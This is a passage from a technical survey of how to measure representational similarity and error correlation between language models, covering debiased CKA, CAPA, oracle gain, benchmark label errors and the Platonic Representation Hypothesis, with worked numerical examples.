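The correction removes the diagonal. Write K̃ and L̃ for the Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonal entries set to zero. Let r_i be the sum of row i in K̃, s_i the sum of row i in L̃, and R and S the totals of all entries. The corrected numerator is

[Σ K̃_ij L̃_ij + RS / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ r_i s_i / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms have the effect of centring without bringing the diagonal back in. *Debiased CKA* uses this expression for the numerator and for both terms under the square root. It ranges from −1 to 1 and averages close to zero for unrelated models, so individual results can be slightly negative.

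Using enough inputs can strain a computer's memory, because the standard calculation holds every activation at once. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a method that computes the terms on small batches of inputs, then averages each term across batches before dividing. This method needs the corrected terms, because the standard ones are most inflated when there are few inputs.

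Even debiased CKA is too low if the researcher records only some of the neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If two systems are perfectly aligned, each with an effective dimension of 300, and the researcher samples 200 neurons from each, their formula gives an expected score of about 0.40 instead of 1. To correct for this, their estimator also leaves out terms that compare a neuron with itself. The bias matters a great deal for brain recordings. Researchers comparing two open-weight language models can usually record every neuron in a layer, so they avoid it unless they discard some activations to save space.

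No refinement can remove the bias completely when neurons are sampled. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Centered Kernel Distance*. All of A's neurons respond to inputs with the same pattern. Each neuron sampled from B has that pattern with probability r, and otherwise has a second, uncorrelated one. The true CKA is r/√(2r² − 2r + 1). The recordings depend on r only through the number of B's sampled neurons with the first pattern, so any estimator's average result is a polynomial in r. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so the two can't agree over any range of r.

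The proof doesn't directly cover the case where a researcher records every neuron and samples only the inputs. Debiased CKA generally still has some bias in that case, because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two other unbiased estimates.

Xiong and colleagues also derive the formula that gave 0.91, but they interpret it in the opposite way. They treat the neurons as a sample from an infinite population. With enough neurons of pure noise, every input is equally far from every other input in both systems, so the two geometries are identical, the true score is 1, and 0.91 is too low. If the neurons are fixed and the inputs are the sample, the true score is 0 and 0.91 is far too high. This second interpretation fits a comparison of two complete language models.

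Xiong and colleagues propose using the *Centered Kernel Distance* instead, which measures the distance between the two centred Gram matrices rather than the angle between them. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator whose variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. They do not claim that the distance is a better measure in general, and merely doubling one model's activations changes it.

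Like CKA, it also gives more weight to large directions. In the same units as the eigenvalues, the distance is 1.4 for the pair with private patterns and 140 for the pair with identical information. Better estimation does not resolve either counterexample.

### Layers, tokens and inputs

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and every pair has its own CKA score. Reporting only the highest score would favour a finding of similarity. The score also depends on exactly where activations are taken. Many networks have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in one such image classifier, activations taken just after these additions resembled each other across blocks, while those taken inside blocks did not.

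The choice of tokens can matter as much. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 picture captions. They compared its final-layer states with those of a vision model that had processed the pictures. Debiased CKA was 0.184 when they averaged the language model's states over the prompt tokens, and 0.410 when they averaged over 128 tokens generated in reply. Because the comparison was with a vision model, these figures are weak evidence of how similar two language models are, but a difference of this size could easily change whether two models are judged similar.

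Wang and colleagues identify averaging as a confounder for alignment between unrelated data, which they examined by shuffling the captions and pictures. Studies that average over different numbers of tokens may therefore not be comparable.

The choice of inputs can also produce a high score. Suppose a researcher mixes questions from a mathematics benchmark and a common-sense benchmark. Almost any competent model will separate the two kinds of question. If that separation is the largest pattern in both models' representations, CKA will be close to 1, however differently the models treat the questions within each benchmark. Cui and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that input statistics are a confound.

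To check how much of a CKA score comes from differences between benchmarks, a researcher can shuffle the questions only within each benchmark. If the score stays high, most of it comes from those differences. An ordinary shuffle doesn't show this, because it mixes the benchmarks together and destroys the shared pattern. Debiasing doesn't help either, because the pattern is real. The researcher can also compute CKA on each benchmark separately.

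Models that resemble each other on one set of inputs may not do so on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training objective was a main influence on how well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another, while architecture and size mattered less.

### Comparing the score with behaviour

The counterexamples are artificial, but CKA can also fail to track behaviour in trained networks. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that in many cases the score was easy to change without substantially changing a network's behaviour. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind in which researchers changed several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, and left the network's function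 almost unaffected.

Davari and colleagues found, among other weaknesses, that CKA responds strongly when a subset of the inputs moves together. For example, a representation might have ten uncorrelated patterns, each with eigenvalue 1. Adding an eleventh direction with eigenvalue 10, in which half of the inputs shift one way and half the other, produces a representation whose CKA with the original is only 0.30, even if later layers give the new direction zero weight and the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Adding the same shift to two unrelated representations of this kind raises the CKA between them from 0 to 0.91.

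These experiments show that the same behaviour can occur with very different CKA scores, so the score alone isn't enough to infer behaviour. They don't show that ordinary scores are misleading, because developers have no obvious reason to manipulate CKA.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA on the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted the layer's principal components (the directions of variation), starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They counted a change as detectable once it produced a larger difference in CKA than retraining the model from another random start.

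CKA crossed this threshold only after 97% of the components were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Orthogonal Procrustes, which measures how far apart two representations remain after the best possible rotation, reached its threshold when about 85% of them were gone and accuracy was 70%. The experiment resembles the first counterexample, but here the small directions come from a real model and matter for a task.

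CKA did better on a test of the opposite failing, which is giving a large difference between two copies of a network that differ only in their random initialization. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer of one BERT copy from the fourth and tenth layers of another, but a version of CCA could not, because the initialization affected it more than large changes in depth did.

Ding and colleagues then scored each measure by how well its rankings agreed with differences in function across 30,480 comparisons. The Procrustes distance performed consistently well, while CKA and CCA fell short in the tests that varied depth or deleted components. In one set of tests, on accuracy with unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance. CKA has done better in other experiments. The survey mentions one in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, and CKA and Procrustes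 both tracked the change in function better than CCA did.

Even a perfect result on this benchmark would not show that CKA measures complementarity, because Ding and colleagues define the functional difference between two representations as the difference in a single number, such as accuracy. Two models that each get 80% of questions right have a difference of zero by this definition, even if they fail on entirely different questions.

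*Stitching* tests function more directly. A researcher connects the first layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained map and checks how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares the two approaches on image classifiers and finds CKA harder to interpret because its values have no intuitive meaning. A stitched network's accuracy can be compared with the original's, but a CKA of 0.6 does not indicate how well a stitch would work. The two measures also diverged significantly on inputs constructed so that the first model represents them in the same way as ordinary ones.

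### A narrower question

With debiasing and suitable controls, CKA still measures how similar two layers are in their largest patterns of variation on a given set of inputs. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, the patterns CKA weights most heavily appear to be the ones that mattered for the task. The dataset had 10 classes, and networks trained from different random starts shared about 10 of the 64 directions in the last hidden layer.

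A test that doesn't rely on CKA has also supported one of its results. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of the network's layers had high CKA similarity to the last one, suggesting that they added little. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

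A score is high or low only relative to some reference. Ding and colleagues' threshold provides one by comparing the score for two models with the score for two copies of the same model trained from different random starts. Few people can afford to retrain a large language model for this purpose, but a developer may have published several such copies of a smaller one. Shuffling the inputs gives the bottom of the scale, and repeating the comparison at several layers and token positions shows how much the result depends on those choices.

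For someone choosing a partner for A, a CKA score that is low but above all these controls is a reason to look more closely at B, though it doesn't show whether the two models differ in which answers they get right. CKA is also symmetric, so it can't show whether B would help A more than A would help B. Its best-supported use is finding which layers of two networks correspond. This could help someone who has already chosen a pair decide which layers to connect when training a link between the models' hidden states.

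## What error correlation measures and what it misses

Error correlation shows whether two models get different questions right, which CKA does not. Together with the two models' accuracies, it determines the oracle gain exactly. These measures do not determine how much of that gain a real combiner will achieve. Faults in a benchmark can also greatly change the correlation while barely changing the oracle gain.

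### Four measures of overlap

In the invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, A and B are both right on 700 and both wrong on 140. Only A is right on 100, and only B is right on 60.

The *Pearson correlation* turns each model's results into a list of ones (right) and zeros (wrong) and measures how closely the two lists move together. If A's accuracy is p, B's is q, and both are right on a share c of the questions, then

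r = (c − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

The product pq is the share both would get right if their results were independent. For A and B, r = (0.70 − 0.608) / 0.171 = 0.54.

*Error consistency* starts from the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, which is 0.84 here. Two accurate models would agree often even if their errors were unrelated. With independent errors, two models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy agree on 50%. Error consistency subtracts this expected agreement:

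κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For A and B, the expected agreement is 0.656, so κ = 0.184 / 0.344 = 0.53. When two models have the same accuracy, κ and r are equal. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) credits the measure to a 2020 paper by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, who used it to compare image classifiers with people. The formula is Cohen's kappa applied to right-or-wrong marks. Some researchers instead apply Cohen's kappa to the chosen options (A, B, C or D), which makes little sense for a benchmark because the order of the options is arbitrary.

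Pearson correlation and error consistency both treat a question that both models miss as agreement, even if the models give different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) take only the questions that both models get wrong and calculate how often the wrong answers match. Suppose the invented questions have four options each, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 70 of the 140 questions they both miss. The agreement rate is 0.50, compared with 1/3 for models that choose among the three wrong options at random. On a benchmark with three to ten options per question, Kim and colleagues calculate a random rate of 0.127.

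The measure uses only questions that both models get wrong, because two accurate models agree on many questions simply by being right. As a result, it doesn't show how often the models fail together. The rate could still be 0.50 if A and B shared 14 errors instead of 140.

Goel and colleagues propose *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), which covers all the questions, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Write a_i and b_i for the probabilities that A and B give to option i. Then

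observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ a_i b_i.

This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If ā and b̄ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option, and each question has k options, then

chance agreement = ā b̄ + (1 − ā)(1 − b̄) / (k − 1).

CAPA is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is calculated on the assumption that independent models spread the probability they don't give to the correct answer evenly over the wrong options. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

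If the models' output probabilities aren't available, a researcher can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. For A and B, the observed agreement is then 0.70 + 0.07 = 0.77 and the chance agreement is 0.608 + 0.048/3 = 0.624, so CAPA is 0.39. For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues recommend dropping the second term of the chance agreement, because independent models would almost never produce the same wrong text.

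CAPA for A and B could be from 0.20, if they never chose the same wrong option, to 0.57, if they did so whenever both were wrong. The oracle gain is 0.06 in either case. Matching wrong answers matter more to someone who uses B to check A, because there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

Right-or-wrong marks can exaggerate the difference between two models. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, they choose opposite answers although they barely differ. CAPA avoids this problem by using the probabilities, but it can make identical models look different. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% on half of a set of two-option questions and 20% on the other half, an exact copy makes the same mistakes, so error consistency is 1. The CAPA between the two copies is only (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36, because two random draws from the same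 uncertain probabilities often differ. A low CAPA may therefore mean that the models are different or merely that they are unsure.

### The ceiling for a pair

Suppose two models have the same error rate, e, and their errors have Pearson correlation r. If the errors were independent, both models would fail on a share e² of the questions. Correlation adds r × e(1 − e), where e(1 − e) is the variance of each model's list of ones and zeros:

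joint failure rate = e² + r e(1 − e).

The oracle gain is the best member's error rate minus the joint failure rate:

oracle gain = e − e² − r e(1 − e) = (1 − r) e(1 − e).

With r = 0.5, the oracle gain is 0.08 for models that err on 20% of questions, and only 0.024 for models that err on 5%. An ideal selector would correct 40% of the best member's errors in the first case and 47.5% in the second, so the more accurate pair is slightly more complementary in proportion to its errors but has far fewer errors to correct. If adding a model must improve accuracy by 0.06 to justify its cost, the more accurate pair can't meet that requirement at any correlation, because its best member errs on only 5% of questions.

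Accuracies usually differ, and then a low correlation can be misleading. With the nested model N, for example, the correlation stays below 1 because A is right more often, so the two lists of results can't match perfectly. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026), the remedy is to divide r by the highest value that the two accuracies allow, √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))), where p is the higher accuracy. With this *accuracy-adjusted correlation*, φ_adj, the oracle gain of any pair is

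q(1 − p)(1 − φ_adj).

The highest possible correlation for A and B is 0.89, so φ_adj is 0.54/0.89 = 0.61. The oracle gain is then 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.06, which matches the earlier count. The table compares B with N and with M, a still weaker nested model that correctly answers only 300 of the 800 questions that A gets right.

| | A and B | A and N | A and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
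| Error consistency | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy-adjusted correlation | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle gain | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Someone choosing the partner with the lowest Pearson correlation or error consistency would pick M, which is never right when A is wrong. The unadjusted measures give the ceiling only when combined with the models' accuracies. That combination is enough for a pair, but Chen proves that with three or more models, even all the pairwise correlations together don't determine the joint failure rate.

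Pearson correlation also makes it hard to compare a pair of weak models with a pair of strong ones. Suppose, as in the copula that Turkmen and colleagues fitted, that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that two models' hidden scores have a correlation of 0.71. If both models err on half the questions, the Pearson correlation of their right-or-wrong marks is 0.50. If both err on 2%, it is only about 0.31, even though the correlation between the hidden scores is unchanged. The *tetrachoric correlation* estimates the correlation between the hidden scores from the four counts, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. It is better for testing whether dependence has grown from one generation of models to the next, but the formulas above require the Pearson correlation.

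### What a real combiner can collect

Correlation helps to fix the oracle gain, but it contains no information about how close a real combiner can come to it.

Ali separates the two issues for a weighted vote. Each model answers every question 24 times, and the vote pools all the answers, with each of the weaker model's answers counting for less. This kind of vote can overrule A even though there are only two models, because repeated answers show how consistently each model favours its choice. The realised gain is

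α × (share only B gets right) − γ × (share only A gets right) + β × (share both get wrong) − δ × (share both get right).

Here α is the rate at which the vote picks the right answer when only B has it, and γ is the rate at which the vote picks a wrong answer when only A has the right one. β is the rate at which the vote is right although both models' most common answers are wrong, and δ is the rate at which the vote is wrong although both are right.

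Ali measured these rates for all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. With 40% of the voting weight on the weaker model, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165. If the same rates applied to the invented pair, the first two terms would equal 0.338 × 0.060 − 0.165 × 0.100 = 0.004, so the vote would gain about 4 questions per thousand out of a possible 60. With equal weights, α and γ were about 0.47 and 0.28, which would make the gain almost zero.

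A is the only correct model more often than B is, so α must be more than 100/60, or 1.67, times as large as γ for these terms to be positive. Whether α is that large depends on how confident each model is when it is right and the other is wrong. For a router, it depends on whether the model to trust can be predicted from the question. Two pairs of models with identical tables of right and wrong answers can differ completely in this respect.

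The table also can't show when two wrong models would produce a right answer together. Suppose A and B each answer a question 24 times. Each gives the right answer 9 times and one particular wrong answer 10 times, but A's wrong answer is different from B's. Both models' most common answers are wrong, but the right answer wins an equally weighted vote with 18 of the 48 answers. Such cases hardly mattered in Ali's experiments, where the β term changed accuracy by less than 0.0012 on average on every dataset.

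They could matter much more for a link between hidden states. In the exclusive-or example, the pair formula gives an oracle gain of 0.25, but a combiner that compares the two bits gains 0.50. Small β values in votes are not evidence against this, because a vote can only count answers the models have already given.

### Why diversity scores follow ability

Some researchers measure overlap with simple shares instead of correlations, such as the disagreement rate (exactly one model right) and the *double fault*, which is another name for a pair's joint failure rate. A question with a double fault contains two errors, and a question with disagreement contains one. The invented pair therefore makes 2 × 140 + 160 = 440 errors in 2,000 answers, an average error rate of 0.22. In general,

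1 − mean accuracy = double fault + ½ × disagreement.

Kim uses this identity to explain why such scores measure little beyond how good the models are. Better models make fewer errors, so the sum on the right must shrink, and usually both of its parts do. At a correlation of 0.5, reducing both models' error rates from 20% to 5% lowers disagreement from 0.16 to 0.05 and double fault from 0.12 to 0.03. Choosing pairs for high disagreement therefore tends to select weak models, and choosing them for low double fault tends to select strong ones, even if the dependence between errors is the same for every pair.

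The identity alone allows disagreement between two equally accurate models with an average error rate of 0.22 to be anywhere from 0 to 0.44. But in the groups of three models that Kim examined on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a group's best and average accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in how the groups ranked on disagreement, and 86% of the variation in how they ranked on double fault.

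Comparing only pairs with the same mean accuracy removes most of this problem, but double fault and disagreement then give the same information, because each extra point of double fault means exactly two fewer points of disagreement. A linear regression that includes both scores and mean accuracy can't estimate a separate effect for each, because any two of them determine the third.

### Wrong answer keys

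A high correlation may suggest that two models have the same gaps in their knowledge, but it can also come from errors in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the models appear to share an error.

Suppose 3% of the questions have wrong keys, all models lose the mark on those questions, and on the rest each model errs independently at a true rate ε. This is an example of what Chen calls a common-shock mixture. The recorded error rate is 0.03 + 0.97ε, and the formula for the correlation simplifies to

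r = 0.03(1 − ε) / (0.03 + 0.97ε).

| True error rate | Recorded error rate | Recorded correlation | True oracle gain | Recorded oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | 0.11 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| 10% | 12.7% | 0.21 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| 5% | 7.9% | 0.36 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 2% | 4.9% | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

The models are equally independent in every row. The correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.60 because true errors become rare while false errors, caused by mistakes in the answer key, stay as common as before and eventually make up most of the recorded errors. A researcher who tracked successive generations of models on this benchmark would see their recorded errors become increasingly correlated, even if the models had no tendency to make the same mistakes.

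The recorded oracle gain, which is the best member's error rate minus the joint failure rate, is only 3% too low. A question that every model fails adds equally to both rates, so the false errors nearly cancel out. When deciding whether to combine two accurate models, it is therefore safer to count the questions that only the second model gets right than to rely on a correlation.

Faults of this kind affect prominent benchmarks. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In a programming benchmark, a test that rejects correct programs has the same effect as a wrong answer key.

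Wrong reference labels distort error correlation more when the models are more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judged which of two responses was better. When they randomly reversed between 1% and 10% of the reference labels, the average error correlation among ten judges stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. These judges were right about 63% of the time. If judges of that accuracy made independent errors, reversing 10% of the labels would produce a correlation of only about 0.025, because the false errors it added would be few compared with the real ones. The result suggests that label errors matter little for weak judges, but it doesn't extend to models that get nearly everything right.

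Wrong keys distort the other measures too. When a question's key is wrong, two good models will usually both give the true answer, which is scored as the same wrong answer. In the last row of the table, such questions would make up well over 90% of the recorded double faults, so the measured agreement when both models are wrong would be close to 1.

To find errors in the answer key, experts can check the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that is wrong according to the key. The researcher can then correct the key and regrade. The experts should also check a random sample of the other questions, because a wrong answer sometimes gets credit due to an error in the key. Agreement among models is not enough to overrule a key, since they may share a misconception.

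Ratings have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues had models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, and any quirk of the human rater affects both models' differences. If two models' own errors are independent and the human's errors vary as much as theirs, the differences will still have a correlation of 0.50. Averaging several people's ratings would reduce this effect.

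A grading fault that affects only one model lowers the error correlation instead. Suppose the grading program marks a random tenth of B's correct answers as wrong. The correlation between A and B falls from 0.54 to 0.45, which makes B look like a better partner, even though the recorded oracle gain falls from 0.060 to 0.054. Researchers can catch this by reading a sample of each model's answers alongside the marks, especially for models that write long replies.

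### Question difficulty

Models also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an error rate of 5% for both models, and half are hard, with an error rate of 35%, and that errors are independent within each half. Across the whole benchmark the correlation is still 0.14, because a question that one model fails is more likely to be hard, and the other model is therefore more likely to fail it too.

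Unlike correlation caused by a wrong answer key, this correlation reflects a real reduction in the gain available on that benchmark. The oracle gain is 0.1375, compared with 0.16 for independent errors at the same average rate. But the correlation would be a poor guide to a different mix of questions. The oracle gain is 0.0475 on the easy half and 0.2275 on the hard half, so anyone who plans to use the pair on hard questions needs to measure it on hard questions. The correlation also doesn't show that the models had similar training or reason in similar ways.

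A researcher can control for difficulty by sorting the questions into difficulty bands and computing the correlation within each one. The difficulty ratings should come from models outside the comparison. If they come from the two models being compared, the hardest band will consist of the questions both models failed, and sorting will remove the overlap the researcher wants to measure. Kim avoided this by using 15 models to rate difficulty and analysing the other 15.

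Outside models used to estimate difficulty must also find the same kinds of question hard as the models being compared. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the error correlation among six frontier judges for difficulty, which they estimated using weaker open-weight judges. The average went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. On the first dataset, the average error correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07, so the two groups mostly got different questions wrong. The adjustment may therefore have missed what was difficult for frontier models, which makes these small changes weak evidence that difficulty explains little of the overlap. Rating difficulty with other frontier models would be a stronger test.

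### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Lucky guesses make models look more complementary than they are. Suppose two models always correctly answer the same 80% of a set of four-option questions and guess at random on the rest. Without guessing, they would make the same errors, so the correlation would be 1 and the oracle gain zero. With guessing, each has an error rate of 15%, the correlation is 0.71, and the oracle gain is 0.0375. No combiner can achieve any of this gain, because nothing in either model or in the question indicates which model's guess will be right.

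The random rate of agreement and the chance term in CAPA both assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, two models with little else in common may both choose it. Shared biases, such as favoring the first option, can also make models agree.

Changing the order of the options helps expose guesses and positional bias. Ali asked each model every four-option question 24 times, once for each possible order. A model that can answer the question will keep choosing the same answer wherever it appears, a model that is guessing will vary its answers, and a model with a positional bias will keep choosing the same position.

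Removing the options altogether is a more thorough remedy. Chen tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with and without the options. On the questions and models common to both versions, average accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51 without the options, and the best model's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.77. Guessing may not explain the whole drop, because options also let a model work backwards or eliminate bad answers. Free-text answers are also harder to grade. Chen used a panel of five language models as graders, and their pairwise agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. If graders share a misconception with the two models they grade, they may mark both models' wrong answers as correct, which would hide some of the joint failures.

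### Noise from sampling answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Chen compared repeated answers from a single model and found an error correlation of 0.80. The errors of two different models can therefore be as similar as possible even if their correlation is below 1.

This noise also creates an apparent oracle gain. If a model has an error rate of 20% and its errors on two attempts have a correlation of 0.80, the pair formula gives an oracle gain of 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. If A were this inconsistent, asking A again would give more than half of B's oracle gain of 0.06.

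The remedy is to sample each model several times and compare their most common answers. The single-model baseline should also be sampled repeatedly, because repetition can improve a model on its own. In Ali's tests on SuperGPQA, taking the most common of 24 answers raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B from 66.1% to 69.0% and that of the weaker Magistral-Small from 36.5% to 47.4%. Comparing a pooled vote with a single answer from the best model would credit the second model with improvements that came from repetition.

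A few repeated samples are enough for an approximate correction. The correction divides the correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their self-correlations, meaning each model's correlation with itself across repeated samples. The result estimates how closely the two models' chances of success rise and fall together across questions. If A and B each had a self-correlation of 0.80, their correlation of 0.54 would become 0.67. The corrected figure is useful for comparing how similar models are, but it should not be used in the pair formula when the combiner will receive one answer from each model, because those answers include the noise.

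Sampling more answers can't make up for having too few questions. In the invented benchmark, the oracle gain comes from the 60 questions that only B gets right, and the gain's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.045 to 0.075. If two models each err on 2% of questions with a correlation of 0.5, only about 10 such questions are expected in 1,000. A count of 10 is compatible with a true rate of 5 to 18 per thousand, so a test of this size could not show whether the second model offered a worthwhile improvement or almost none.

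## How similar the internal representations of current models are

Anyone with two models' answers can measure error correlation, but almost all evidence on internal similarity comes from open-weight models. Much of this research tests a 2024 claim that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks grow, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if their architectures and kinds of training data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" are shadows of the same animal, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on text might both learn the same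 relations among animals.

In one test, language models were given the captions of 1,024 pictures, and vision models were given the pictures. For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

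Besides CKA, Huh and colleagues used *mutual k-nearest neighbours*. For each caption, this measure lists the k captions (usually ten) whose vectors are closest in the language model, and the k pictures closest to the matching picture in the vision model. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common, averaged over all items. It depends only on which items are close to each other, so stretching all the distances has no effect. For n items, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

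The trend in CKA is mostly an artefact of model size, for two reasons that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider models have more dimensions per input, which inflates standard CKA, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which inflates the highest score among those pairs. Better language models are usually wider and deeper, so their scores would rise with ability even if they were no more similar to the vision models.

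Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They mix up the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50, but 0.58 if τ is 0.05.

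Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of items showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same calibration.

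These results concern a language model paired with a vision model. Two language models that process the same text already have much more in common, so their similarity has to be measured directly.

### Comparing language models on single words

Murphy and Brostow used debiased CKA to make this comparison across 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3). The models have between 160 million and 32 billion parameters, and all are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The inputs were 1,456 common words.

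The average CKA between activations of models from different families was 0.76 in late layers, 87% of the way through each network. Shuffling the words reduced the score to almost zero, so the similarity is real. Its size depends on how the activations are processed, however. Limiting extreme activations to the 95th percentile raised the average to 0.88.

Murphy and Brostow also compared how hidden states affect what the models write. For each word, they calculated the direction in the hidden state that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They call these directions the model's *J-space*. Its average CKA across families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The models' output matrices, which turn the final hidden state into a score for each word, already had a CKA of 0.64.

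Larger models were only slightly more alike. J-space CKA rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with most of the rise below one billion parameters. Neighbour overlap rose by 0.068 per tenfold increase.

This is good evidence that language models from different developers organise common words in similar ways, but weak evidence about complementarity, because two models can both place "wolf" close to "dog" and still differ in which mathematics problems they can solve.

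### Comparing language models on questions

Usama and Chang recorded activations while models read benchmark questions. Most of their averages cover the 91 possible pairs among 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They repeated the comparison by difficulty with two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters included. They used standard CKA, without debiasing, and four of their results seem to contradict the idea that similar representations go with similar competence:

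| What they compared | Higher CKA | Lower CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the questions | Hard: 0.897 | Easy: 0.830 |
| Stage of processing | Earlier layers: 0.875 | Later layers: 0.274 |
| The two models' answers | Different: 0.951 | Same: 0.906 |
| Training | Untrained models: 0.864 | Trained models: 0.612 |

Usama and Chang conclude that language models encode questions in similar ways but then process them differently, and that similarity is greatest where the models fail. If they are right, a high CKA would be a poor reason to reject a pair of models. But the four results are not equally reliable.

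The models' representations were more similar on hard questions than on easy ones, as measured by both CKA and neighbour overlap (0.645 against 0.584 for the latter). A question counts as hard if at most 4 of the 14 models solved it (201 questions) and as easy if at least 10 did (224 questions). With so few questions and thousands of dimensions, standard CKA can exceed 0.9 for unrelated activations, so the CKA scores themselves are weak evidence of similarity. The difference in CKA between the groups is stronger evidence because the groups are almost the same size. That difference was about as large when the two bigger models were included.

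A test on four base models gives the best evidence that small samples did not produce the difference in CKA between hard and easy questions. CKA was 0.962 on the 173 hard questions and 0.827 on the 100 easy ones. Smaller samples inflate CKA more, so inflation should have raised the score for the easy questions more.

The groups may still contain different mixtures of the four benchmarks, which could affect CKA. Within single benchmarks, CKA was higher on hard questions than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 in common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few ways to solve an arithmetic problem, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

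Group size could also explain the reversal. Each benchmark has 200 questions divided among three levels of difficulty, and Usama and Chang do not report how many fall into each. If few science questions were hard and few mathematics problems were easy, small-sample inflation would raise the two scores that came out higher. Recomputing the scores with debiased CKA would test this. On the five questions that all 14 models solved, CKA was 0.912, but this is uninformative because almost any two sets of activations score close to 1 on five inputs.

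The marks used to define difficulty are also questionable. Qwen-2.5-14B's recorded accuracy is 51.0%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same series has 55.0%. Larger models in a series usually do better, so the grading program may have misread some answers.

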